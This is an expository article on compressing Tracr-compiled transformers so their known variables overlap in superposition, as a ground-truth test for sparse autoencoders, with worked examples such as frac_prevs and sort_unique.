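# Compressed compiled transformers as a test of superposition and sparse autoencoders

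## Compiled transformers, superposition and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing a person can name, which they call a feature of the model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found directions in a one-layer language model that respond to Arabic script and to strings of DNA letters.

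It is hard to check whether the list is right, because a language model learns its features from data and nobody has a record of them. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to serve the purpose that test loss serves elsewhere in machine learning, and found nothing satisfactory. The field has since settled on proxy scores, such as how well a simple classifier can identify a text's language from a few of the autoencoder's units. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of these proxies and judged two unfit for use. At some settings, both scores fell as the autoencoder trained, so by these measures an untrained autoencoder would be better than a trained one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained autoencoders with versions whose encoder or decoder was frozen at random values, and on one probing test the frozen versions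 came within 3–8% of the trained ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that without a known answer, nobody can verify whether the directions are real features or by-products of the reconstruction.

A compiled transformer has the same architecture as a language model, but a compiler constructs its weights from a written program, so the name and location of every variable in its internal state are known. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced the compiler that most of this work depends on. If a researcher compresses such a model into fewer dimensions, the variables have to share those dimensions, much as the features of a language model are thought to do. The researcher can then compare the output of a sparse autoencoder with the variables in the program.

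### Transformers and RASP

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which in a language model are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back to it, so later layers can use what earlier layers computed.

Layers of two kinds alternate. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position by itself. An attention layer, which consists of one or more heads, carries information between positions. If the matrix $x$ holds one residual vector per row, a head computes

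$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x\,W_{QK}\,x^T), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}.$$

The softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. So $W_{QK}$ determines how much each position draws on every other, and $W_{OV}$ determines what information moves between them and which directions of the residual stream it goes into.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, a small programming language designed around these two kinds of layer. Its variables are sequences as long as the input. The two built-in variables are `tokens`, which is the input itself, and `indices`, which holds the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Programs build everything else by applying operations to these two.

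An elementwise operation changes each entry independently of the others. On the input "hello", `3*indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12]. Such an operation corresponds to an MLP layer.

A select-aggregate operation moves information between positions, as attention does. `select` takes two sequences and a condition on pairs of values, and returns a matrix of true and false entries that shows which positions each position draws on. `aggregate` then averages a third sequence over the positions that `select` marked true. Suppose the first row of the matrix marks only the first position, the second row marks the first two, and the third row marks all three. Aggregating [10, 20, 30] with this matrix gives [10, 15, 20]. The language shares two restrictions with transformers: it has no loops whose length depends on the input, and whether one position draws on another depends on that pair alone.

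Weiss and colleagues used RASP mainly to reason about architecture, such as how many layers and heads suffice for a task. They also trained transformers to imitate RASP solutions, and one reached 99.9% test accuracy at counting, for each token, how many distinct tokens occur as often as it does. But that model learned its weights by gradient descent, with the RASP solution's attention patterns as an extra training target, so its internal state still needed interpreting.

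### From a program to weights

Tracr writes the weights directly, without training. It first traces the program into a graph with one node per operation, then works out which values each node can take. This set is finite because the vocabulary and the input length are finite. Using a library of hand-built components, it translates every elementwise operation into an MLP block and every select-aggregate pair into an attention head. Finally, it assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few.

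A compiled transformer can serve as an answer key because of how its residual stream is laid out. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves it for that variable from the first layer to the last. For example, according to DeepMind's documentation for the compiler, the first node might write to the first five components of the vector and the second node to the next five. A planted variable is one that the compiler places in this way. Planted variables never interfere with each other, and anyone with the program can label every coordinate.

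A variable takes up one dimension or several, depending on its encoding. Under categorical encoding, the default, Tracr sets aside one dimension for each possible value and puts a 1 in the dimension for the current value and a 0 in the rest. Under numerical encoding, it stores the value as a magnitude in a single dimension. A position between 0 and 4 therefore takes up five dimensions under categorical encoding and one under numerical encoding.

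The programmer cannot always choose freely between categorical and numerical variables. Tracr's attention heads can compare only categorical variables when computing attention patterns, but averaging over several positions requires numerical ones. If a head averages the categorical codes for "a" and "b", it gets half of each, which is not the code of any token, whereas averaging the numbers 0 and 1 gives 1/2, as intended. Tracr therefore allows a head to carry a categorical variable only if the head never averages over more than one position.

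A compiled model also needs a special token, `bos` ("beginning of sequence"), at the start of every input. A row of RASP's selection matrix may be entirely false, but softmax weights must add up to 1, so the compiled head attends to `bos` when no other position qualifies. To keep selection sharp, Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 before the softmax. A position that scores 1 lower than a position meeting the condition then gets a weight about $e^{100}$ times smaller, so for practical purposes the head computes RASP's exact average.

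### The frac_prevs model

The running example in the Tracr paper is a program that computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks the positions that hold an "x". The second makes each position select itself and every earlier position, so "previous" includes the current token. The third averages the marks over the selected positions.

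With a vocabulary of a, b, c and x, the compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input and two hold what the program computes.

| Dimensions | Number | What they hold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos`, `tokens:pad` | 6 | the current token, categorical | input embedding |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | 5 | the position, categorical | input embedding |
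| `one` | 1 | the constant 1 | input embedding |
| `is_x` | 1 | 1 at an "x", otherwise 0, numerical | first MLP layer |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | the answer, numerical | second attention layer |

The `pad` token fills up short inputs, and `one` gives the MLP layers a constant to build a bias from.

For the input bos, x, a, c, x, the embedding step fills the twelve input dimensions. At the position of "a", for example, `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one` each hold 1 (the position count leaves out `bos`), and all other dimensions hold 0. The architecture always begins with attention, but this program doesn't need it yet, so the first attention layer does nothing. The first MLP layer reads the token dimensions and writes a 1 into `is_x` at both positions that hold an "x". The second attention layer runs the other two lines of the program.

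| Token | `is_x` | Values that the head averages | `frac_prevs` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
| c | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| x | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 |

The second MLP layer again does nothing, and the output step reads the answer from `frac_prevs`.

After the last layer, only four or five of the small model's 14 dimensions are nonzero at any of these four positions, so most of the planted variables' values are absent most of the time. The variables are far from independent, though. Exactly one token dimension is on at each position, `one` is always on, and `is_x` repeats `tokens:x`. Each coordinate has a label, so no one needs a sparse autoencoder to read the model as it stands. Lindner and colleagues count this among the unrealistic features of their models. Rotating the coordinates would hide the labels but leave the variables at right angles, and the variables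 have to overlap to create the difficulty that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve.

### Superposition

This overlap is called superposition. It lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form. A space of $m$ dimensions can hold only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $m$. A network could in principle use these directions if it tolerates a little interference between features.

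Their toy model is the smallest network in which this can happen. It takes a vector $x$ of $n$ feature values, compresses it to $m < n$ dimensions and tries to get the original back:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the smaller space. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where the weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Each feature is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

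With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represents depends on the sparsity $S$. When the features are dense, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represents four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

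Only the last two arrangements are superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which reworks the same toy model with equally important features, identifies superposition by counting the features that the network represents. Up to $m$ features can all be at right angles to each other, but if there are more than $m$, some must overlap. A network that only discards features therefore compresses its input without superposition.

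When features overlap, one active feature can cause a false reading on another, which is called interference. The diagonal of $W^TW$ shows how strongly each feature registers, and the other entries show how much each feature interferes with the rest. For a regular pentagon of unit vectors, these entries are the cosines of the angles between the vectors. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two features farther away. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A bias of −0.31 also removes the false positive ones but lowers the reading for feature 1, which longer vectors can correct.

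If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their vectors add up to one of length 0.62 that points exactly along feature 2, which lies between them. Feature 2 active by itself at strength 0.62 gives the same two-dimensional vector, so the vector alone can't distinguish the two cases. The network's output is also wrong here. Such collisions have to be rare, and they are when features are sparse. If five independent features are each active a tenth of the time, exactly one is active on 33% of inputs, two on 7%, and more than two on under 1%.

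Elhage and colleagues make the same argument through the loss. If the model has no ReLU, the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|W_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum rewards the network for representing a feature, and the second charges it for every pair of directions that are not perpendicular. In this linear case the charge always outweighs the reward once the dimensions run out. With a ReLU and highly sparse inputs, the inputs with a single active feature dominate the loss, and for those inputs the second sum changes to

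$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

when the active feature has strength 1. Negative interference now costs nothing. That explains the opposite pairs at 80% sparsity. It also explains why both ingredients, the sparse features and the nonlinearity, are necessary.

The simplest case of this trade-off has two features and one dimension. The network can drop one feature, or it can represent the two in opposite directions, in which case they cancel when both are active. The better choice switches abruptly as the features' sparsity and relative importance vary.

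How far this carries over to larger networks is an open question, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The features in their toy model are independent random numbers, and the basic version of the network only stores and recovers them. The same researchers also built a toy model that computes absolute values in superposition. But according to Lindner and colleagues, earlier work had examined superposition only in networks of at most two layers that run very simple algorithms. The planted variables of a compiled transformer depend on one another, and later layers need them to finish a computation.

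### Sparse autoencoders

If a network holds features in superposition, recovering them means reconstructing a long vector from a short one. This is impossible in general, because many long vectors give the same short one. It is often possible if the long vector is known to be mostly zeros, which sparse autoencoders assume.

In the standard form, which Bricken and colleagues used, the autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes

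$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one hidden unit, or latent, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that latent's direction. These columns form the dictionary, which usually has more latents than $x$ has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion data points of activations from a 512-neuron layer.

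Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations, which encourages most latents to be zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its strength. The average number of latents active on one input is called L0. It is also common to fix the length of every decoder column at 1, as *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) does in a study of transformers for time-series forecasting. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty without making the latents sparser, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

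The L1 penalty is a proxy for the number of active latents, but it also shrinks their values. Suppose an activation is exactly $a$ times a dictionary direction of length 1, and the corresponding latent has value $f$. The loss is $(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$ when $a > \lambda/2$, so the latent's value is too low even though its direction is exactly right. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) avoids this with the TopK variant, which sets all but the $k$ largest latents on each input to zero and is trained on reconstruction error alone.

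Bricken and colleagues decided against stronger dictionary learning algorithms, partly because they worried that these could extract features the model itself cannot access. An encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU is roughly as powerful as an MLP layer, so the model's next layer could plausibly extract any feature that the encoder can.

*Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, however, that the loss depends only on the activations of one layer, not on the computation that produced them or the layers that will use them. A low loss shows that the dictionary describes the activations compactly, but not that the model computes with the dictionary's directions. On a language model, researchers can only investigate this indirectly. Bricken and colleagues, for example, deleted a latent's contribution and observed how the model's predictions changed.

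### The proposed test

The question has a direct answer on a compiled transformer. In an appendix on possible uses of Tracr, Lindner and colleagues suggested that researchers might try to reverse the superposition that a compression procedure induces, using ideas from compressed sensing and dictionary learning. Their own experiments covered only the compression.

The plan uses only existing parts. A researcher compiles a program, learns a matrix $W$ that maps the model's $D$ residual dimensions to a smaller number $d$, runs inputs through the compressed model and trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream. Each column of $W$ is a planted direction, which represents either one value of a planted variable or the variable's magnitude. The researcher can then compare these columns one by one with the columns of the decoder.

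Synthetic benchmarks also provide known features, with less work. Chanin used one with 16,384 features, far more than any small compiled program has. It generates activations by adding up random directions under set rules about which features may occur together. But no network computes these features, and no later layer reads them. In the compressed `frac_prevs` model, by contrast, the second attention layer must use `is_x` to produce the right answer, and the program specifies how it is used.

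Lindner and colleagues advise treating any evaluation on compiled models as a minimum bar. Compiled models are simpler than learned ones and better fit the assumptions interpretability researchers already make, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on a language model. A failure would be harder to dismiss if the compressed model meets two conditions. It must still compute the program's variables, or they are the wrong ground truth, and it must represent more of them than it has dimensions, or there is no superposition to undo.

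## How the residual stream is compressed

Lindner and colleagues compress a compiled model by placing one learned matrix between its residual stream and its layers. This shrinks the stream to $d$ dimensions, while the layers keep their Tracr weights and still work in the original $D$ dimensions.

### One matrix for every read and write

The compression matrix $W$ has $d$ rows and $D$ columns. When the input embedding or a layer produces an output $u$ with $D$ entries, the model adds $Wu$ to the compressed stream $z$. Each layer receives $W^Tz$, which has $D$ entries, as its input. The model uses the same $W$ throughout, from the embedding to the output step. The Tracr paper gives the shape of $W$ as $D$ by $d$, but $d$ by $D$ fits the paper's rule for reads and writes and its plots of $W^TW$, which compare the original dimensions with one another.

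Since every write is linear, the compressed stream always equals $Wr$, where $r$ is the sum of all the outputs so far. The next layer therefore receives

$$W^TWr = Mr, \qquad M = W^TW.$$

So the compressed model behaves like the compiled model with the $D \times D$ matrix $M$ inserted in front of every layer. $M$ would have no effect if it were the identity matrix, but its rank is at most $d$, so when $d < D$ it must change some vectors $r$. The compression can still succeed if those vectors never occur, or if the changes affect only dimensions that no layer uses.

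A researcher can also merge $W$ into the frozen weights. For example, an attention head's matrix $W_{QK}$ becomes the $d \times d$ matrix $W\,W_{QK}\,W^T$. The result is an ordinary transformer with a $d$-dimensional residual stream.

The compressed model's behaviour depends on $W$ only through $M$, and rotating all the columns of $W$ together leaves $M$ unchanged. For a model with $D = 14$ and $d = 8$, 28 of the 112 degrees of freedom in $W$ only set this rotation. The individual coordinates of the compressed stream therefore have no special meaning, and Elhage and colleagues call such a basis non-privileged. Two training runs can produce models that behave identically but have different planted directions, so a sparse autoencoder trained on one run has to be scored against that run's $W$.

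### The training objective

Training changes $W$ and nothing else. Lindner and colleagues minimise the average over inputs $x$ of two losses with equal weight, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{i} \big(h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big)^2.$$

The compiled model returns $f(x)$, and its $i$-th layer writes the vector $h_i(x)$. For the compressed model, the same two quantities are $\hat f_W(x)$ and $\hat h_{W,i}(x)$. The output loss is the mean squared error if the program returns numbers and the softmax cross-entropy if it returns categories. Other weightings of the two terms gave similar results.

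The layer loss discourages the model from reaching the right answer through a different computation. In the `frac_prevs` model, it penalizes the first MLP layer if its output differs from `is_x`, and the second attention layer if its output differs from `frac_prevs`. The penalty does not guarantee that the computation stays the same. When Lindner and colleagues compressed a sorting program, `sort_unique`, the model still changed the encoding of one variable.

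Under either loss, a variable in the compressed model's residual stream matters only if some layer's output or the final answer depends on it, so the program determines how important each variable is. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the researchers choose the importance of each feature.

Lindner and colleagues trained with AdamW, a variant of stochastic gradient descent, for 300,000 steps on batches of 256, with averaging parameters $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The learning rate fell linearly from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half of training. Each run took one to four hours on two CPU cores. With four ordinary tokens and at most five positions, the `frac_prevs` model has only 1,364 possible inputs, so one can check a compressed version on all of them.

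They also used a weight decay of 0.1, which pulls every entry of $W$ towards zero at each step. At these learning rates, weight decay alone would shrink a column to less than a thousandth of its initial length by the end of training, so a planted direction survives only if the gradients of the losses counteract the decay.

### Three features in two dimensions

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show when a ReLU can remove interference and when it can't. Place three directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

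$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\[2pt] 0 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^TW = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\[2pt] -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\[2pt] -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a feature vector by $W^TW$ gives the readings that a layer would receive.

| True values | Readings | After a ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
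| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, all the interference is negative and a ReLU removes it. With two, the ReLU removes the false reading on the third feature, but the two active features are read at half strength. With all three, the directions cancel and every reading is zero. Unequal values are also distorted. The LessWrong explainer *toy models of superposition simplified by hand* uses the feature values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6. With the directions above, these give readings of −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

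This is because the three directions add up to zero. Adding the same amount to all three features leaves the compressed vector unchanged, so no decoder can recover that amount from the vector alone. This doesn't matter for a categorical variable with three possible values, because exactly one value is active at a time and only the first row of the table occurs.

Elhage and colleagues summarise such a matrix with two numbers per feature. The length $\|W_i\|$ shows whether the model represents feature $i$ at all. The sum

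$$\sum_{j \neq i} (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2,$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1, shows how much the feature shares its direction with others. It is 0 for a feature at right angles to all the rest. At 1 or above, some combination of other features can produce as strong a reading on feature $i$ as the feature itself. In this example it is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for every feature.

### What interference does to a frozen attention head

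The ReLU in the last column of the table belongs to the toy model, and Lindner and colleagues' compression has no equivalent. Their MLP layers contain a ReLU, but it acts after the frozen input weights have combined the readings, so it removes interference only where those weights and their biases bring the result to zero or below. An attention head has no ReLU between the stream and its scores, so negative readings enter the scores at full size.

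Suppose the three directions stand for `indices:0`, `indices:1` and `indices:2` in a compiled model with three positions. Before scaling, Tracr's scores form a table $S$ with a 1 for every pair of positions the program selects and a 0 for every other pair. The compressed head reads both positions through $M$, so it computes $MSM$ instead of $S$.

If the program selects equal positions (`indices == indices`), then $S$ is the identity matrix. The compressed scores are 1.5 for a matching pair and −0.75 for the others. Compression widens the gap between these scores from 1 to 2.25, so the head selects the right position even without a ReLU.

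The `frac_prevs` program uses the condition `<=`, so each position selects itself and every earlier position. The same compression gives the wrong result for this program.

| Current position | Compiled scores for positions 0, 1, 2 | Compressed scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75, −0.75, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0.75, −0.75 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 1 | −0.75, 0, 0.75 |

In every row, the current position's score is now at least 0.75 higher than the other two. Tracr multiplies the scores by 100, so the current position gets at least $e^{75}$ times the weight of either other position. Its score is also higher than that of the `bos` token, which Tracr fixes at 0.5 in such heads, provided that the dimensions that produce the `bos` score stay intact. The head therefore copies the value at the current position instead of averaging. On the input "x, a", the answer at "a" should be 1/2, but the compressed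 head returns 0.

Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the softmax output, but small differences between scores that should be equal do. If two positions should each get half the weight, a difference of 0.01 between their scores changes the split to 73% and 27%, and a difference of 0.001 changes it to 52.5% and 47.5%. Errors in the values being averaged are less serious, since a head that reads every `is_x` wrong by 0.01 returns an average that is wrong by 0.01.

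This failure is not inevitable, because the learned directions need not sit at 120 degrees and training can change their lengths as well as their angles. But a head that averages over several positions tolerates far less interference in its scores than the toy model tolerates in its output, and because the other weights are frozen, training can correct the interference only by changing $W$.

### The compressed frac_prevs model

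Lindner and colleagues compressed the `frac_prevs` model to a range of sizes and compared the final losses. With about six or more dimensions, the compressed model performed essentially as well as the original, which has 14, but its performance began to decline below six.

They then examined $W^TW$ for a model with eight dimensions.

| Original dimensions | Result at $d = 8$ | Role in the program |
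|---|---|---|
| `tokens:x`, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` | mostly separate dimensions | the answer depends on them |
| `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c` | discarded | the program never needs to tell them apart |
| `indices:0` to `indices:4` | overlapping directions | the attention head compares positions |

The objective explains why the compression discards these tokens. The first MLP layer has to output 1 at an "x" and 0 elsewhere, which doesn't require distinguishing the other three letters. Keeping their directions would not lower either loss, and any overlap with a variable that the program uses could raise both.

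The positions overlap because only one of them is active at a time. Lindner and colleagues regard this as consistent with earlier findings on superposition that sparse features share space most easily when they do not occur together. However, the worked example shows that mutually exclusive values can still interfere with a head that has to give several positions equal weight, so the overlap in the trained matrix must be of a kind that does not stop this head from working.

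#### Why is_x and tokens:x share space

`is_x` and `tokens:x` mostly have dimensions separate from the other variables, but their directions partly overlap with each other. Lindner and colleagues attribute this overlap to the information the two variables share, since `is_x` is 1 exactly where the token is "x". They differ only in that `is_x` stays empty until the first MLP layer writes it.

A short calculation shows why this overlap need not cost anything. Write $t$ for the direction of `tokens:x` and $s$ for that of `is_x`, and suppose both are perpendicular to everything else that the model keeps. The first MLP layer reads `tokens:x` when `is_x` is still empty, so it gets the right value if $\|t\| = 1$. By the time the second attention layer reads `is_x`, both variables are active at every "x", and the reading is

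$$\|s\|^2 + s \cdot t.$$

This has to equal 1. Two perpendicular directions of length 1 satisfy the condition. So does a single shared direction in which $s$ has length $a \approx 0.618$, the positive solution of $a^2 + a = 1$. One dimension then represents both variables, and every reading the program uses is exact. The reading on `tokens:x` rises to 1.618 after the first MLP layer, but no later layer uses it.

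In the shared arrangement, Elhage and colleagues' measure of overlap is 1 for `is_x`. If the features were independent, this would mean that activating another feature could produce the same reading as activating `is_x`. Here that reading is correct, because `is_x` should be 1 whenever `tokens:x` is. Interference between two planted directions therefore depends on when their variables are active and which layers read them, as well as on the angle between the directions.

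#### Comparison with PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to reduce the number of dimensions without training a network. It keeps the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most and drops the rest. Lindner and colleagues applied it to the same model and kept the first eight components. Their own procedure retained the variables the task requires, such as `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, and discarded unimportant ones such as `tokens:a`, but PCA did not make this distinction.

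Ranking dimensions by variance does not separate those the program uses from those it ignores, because a variable's variance does not depend on what later layers do with it. Suppose the inputs are random strings of five letters, each equally likely to be a, b, c or x. The dimension `tokens:a` is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is 0.19. The answer, `frac_prevs`, is an average over several tokens and varies less, with a variance of about 0.09 across the five positions. A ranking by variance therefore places `tokens:a`, which the program ignores, above the program's output.

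The linear version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model behaves much like PCA. The compression of a compiled model is also linear at each read and write, but it can differ from PCA because its losses depend on what the layers compute from the values they read, and those computations include the nonlinear functions softmax and ReLU.

### Other ways to compress

Lindner and colleagues chose a single shared matrix for simplicity. The alternatives they list are a different matrix for each layer, separate matrices for reading and writing, and training other weights along with $W$. They think these changes could make the model more expressive and perhaps more realistic, but would enforce the original computation less strictly.

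**A matrix for each layer.** If layer $l$ has its own matrix $W_l$, it receives the sum of $W_l^TW_ku_k$ over all earlier layers $k$, where $u_k$ is the output of layer $k$. This is closer to a learned transformer, in which every layer has its own input and output weights. A layer could also avoid interference from variables it doesn't use. But one layer may write a variable along a different direction from those that later layers use to read it. The variable would still be known from the program, but a researcher would have to decide which of these directions an autoencoder should find.

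**Separate read and write matrices.** The model can write with $W$ and read with an independent $D \times d$ matrix $V$, so that each layer receives $VWr$. This is also more realistic, because learned transformers need not read along the directions in which they write. It can also remove some interference. For example, two features at 60 degrees to each other in a plane interfere if the model reads along those same directions. Reading each feature along a line perpendicular to the other avoids this.

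Elhage and colleagues tie the two matrices in their toy model to avoid ambiguity about which direction represents a feature. The `frac_prevs` program illustrates a further reason to tie them in a compiled model. With separate matrices, the second attention layer could read `is_x` from the direction of `tokens:x`. The column of $W$ for `is_x` could then be zero, and the variable would never enter the stream. The layer loss would not detect this, because the first MLP layer would still produce the right output before $W$ erased it. A shared matrix prevents this. If $s$ and $t$ are the directions of `is_x` and `tokens:x`, and $\|t\| = 1$, the condition $\|s\|^2 + s \cdot t = 1$ requires $s$ to have a length of at least 0.618.

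Training may also make the layers compute something other than what they were compiled to compute, because an MLP layer with frozen weights between two trainable matrices is close to a trainable MLP layer.

**Unfrozen weights.** Training the layers along with $W$ would let them adapt to the overlap. For instance, an attention head could learn a smaller factor than 100, or score positions in a way that restores the ties in the example above. This alternative most resembles ordinary training, in which a language model's layers and representations develop together. It also gives up the most control, because the compiled weights would be only a starting point and only the layer loss would train the model to keep following its program.

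**A plain rotation.** Lindner and colleagues also mention rotation, which adds some realism by hiding the model's labels. If $W$ is a square matrix that rotates the $D$ dimensions, $W^TW$ is exactly the identity, so the model computes what it did before without any training. But the planted directions stay perpendicular, so there is no superposition. A rotated model is a useful control because if a sparse autoencoder fails on it, superposition cannot be the cause.

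**An added ReLU.** Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compressed compiled programs for reversing and sorting sequences. They kept the idea of a learned projection but passed the activations through

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx),$$

so that small interference terms could cancel as they do in the toy model. In the example with three positions, this ReLU turns the readings 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0. The attention head then gets exactly the scores that Tracr intended, and its average is correct again. The formula has no bias term, however, so positive interference passes through unchanged.

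Applying a ReLU to each reading is more realistic for an MLP layer than for an attention head. Elhage and colleagues justify the ReLU in their toy model by arguing that real networks have an activation function wherever they compute with their features. That describes an MLP layer well, but an attention head computes its scores from linear readings. The extra ReLU also can't be merged into the frozen weights, so the compressed model is no longer a standard transformer. Finally, the ReLU sets negative readings to zero, which would erase the negative values of any numerical variable.

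Bereska and colleagues also changed the objective. Their output loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the compressed model's output probabilities are from the original ones. They averaged the layer loss over layers instead of summing it, and gave it a weight of 1, compared with 0.01 for the output loss. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally, so this change puts much more emphasis on preserving the internal computation. But Bereska and colleagues trained for at most 500 epochs and stopped early once the model reached 100% accuracy. Accuracy depends only on the output, so training could end while the layers still differed from those of the compiled model.

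## Whether the compressed model still runs the original program

A compressed model can give the right answer on every input without computing it the way its program does. An autoencoder trained on the residual stream can only find variables that the model stores there. The program's variables are therefore a valid answer key only if the compression is faithful, meaning that the model still computes them. Lindner and colleagues checked this for a sorting program, and the compression appears not to have been faithful.

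### The sort_unique model

The program `sort_unique` sorts a sequence of numbers that has no duplicates. For each token, it counts the smaller tokens and stores the count in the variable `target_pos`, which is the token's place in the sorted order. (The Tracr paper's code uses `<=` here, but its text describes counting only smaller tokens, which is correct when positions are numbered from 0.) On the input 30, 10, 20, `target_pos` is 2, 0, 1. Each position then copies the token whose `target_pos` equals its own index, which gives 10, 20, 30.

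In the compiled model, the first attention head spreads its weight evenly over `bos` and the $w$ smaller tokens. It copies a 1 from `bos` and a 0 from everywhere else, so its output is $1/(1+w)$. The first MLP layer converts this number back to $w$ and stores it as the categorical variable `target_pos`. The second attention head matches `target_pos` against the positions and moves the tokens.

The compressed model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs differed from those of the compiled model. Lindner and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between them stayed around 0.8, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. They traced the difference to the variable `target_pos`. The compiled model encodes it with one dimension for each possible value, while the compressed model seems to use a single dimension, which suggests that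 the encoding changed from categorical to numerical.

They inferred the switch from average layer outputs and did not test it by intervening on the model. A short calculation suggests that the switch can't be the whole explanation. For a given position, the second head's score for each candidate token is a linear function of the stream at that token. If candidates differed only in the magnitude of `target_pos`, the highest score would always go to the smallest or largest magnitude, so the head could never pick the token with the middle value of three.

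The output of the first head could make up the difference. It is still in the stream, because layers only add to the stream, and $1/(1+w)$ is a curved function of $w$. For position $i$, the score

$$-\frac{1}{1+w} - \frac{w}{(1+i)^2}$$

is highest when $w = i$. At position 1, for example, it is −1, −0.75 and −0.83 for $w$ = 0, 1 and 2. So the compressed model might combine a numerical `target_pos` with the earlier variable, or it might use the tokens themselves. The published measurements do not settle this.

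#### How the switch would affect an autoencoder's score

Suppose `target_pos` takes the values 0 to 4 equally often. The compiler's labels give five planted directions, each of which should be active a fifth of the time. Suppose also that the compressed model stores the variable as one magnitude, which is 0 when the value is 0. An autoencoder that finds this encoding represents the variable with a single latent, whose activation grows with the value.

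The latent's direction can match the column of $W$ for the one dimension still in use. The other four planted directions have no match, so the autoencoder recovers one out of five. The matching latent is active for four different values, but the key allows only one, so three quarters of its activations count as false positives. The autoencoder therefore scores poorly despite describing the model correctly. An autoencoder that returned all five columns of $W$ would score perfectly, although the model no longer uses those directions separately.

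Lindner and colleagues call the result a setback because the compiler's annotations are no longer the exact ground truth. They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies could reveal how networks naturally represent a computation, without the need to reverse-engineer a whole model.

### Comparing layers and training probes

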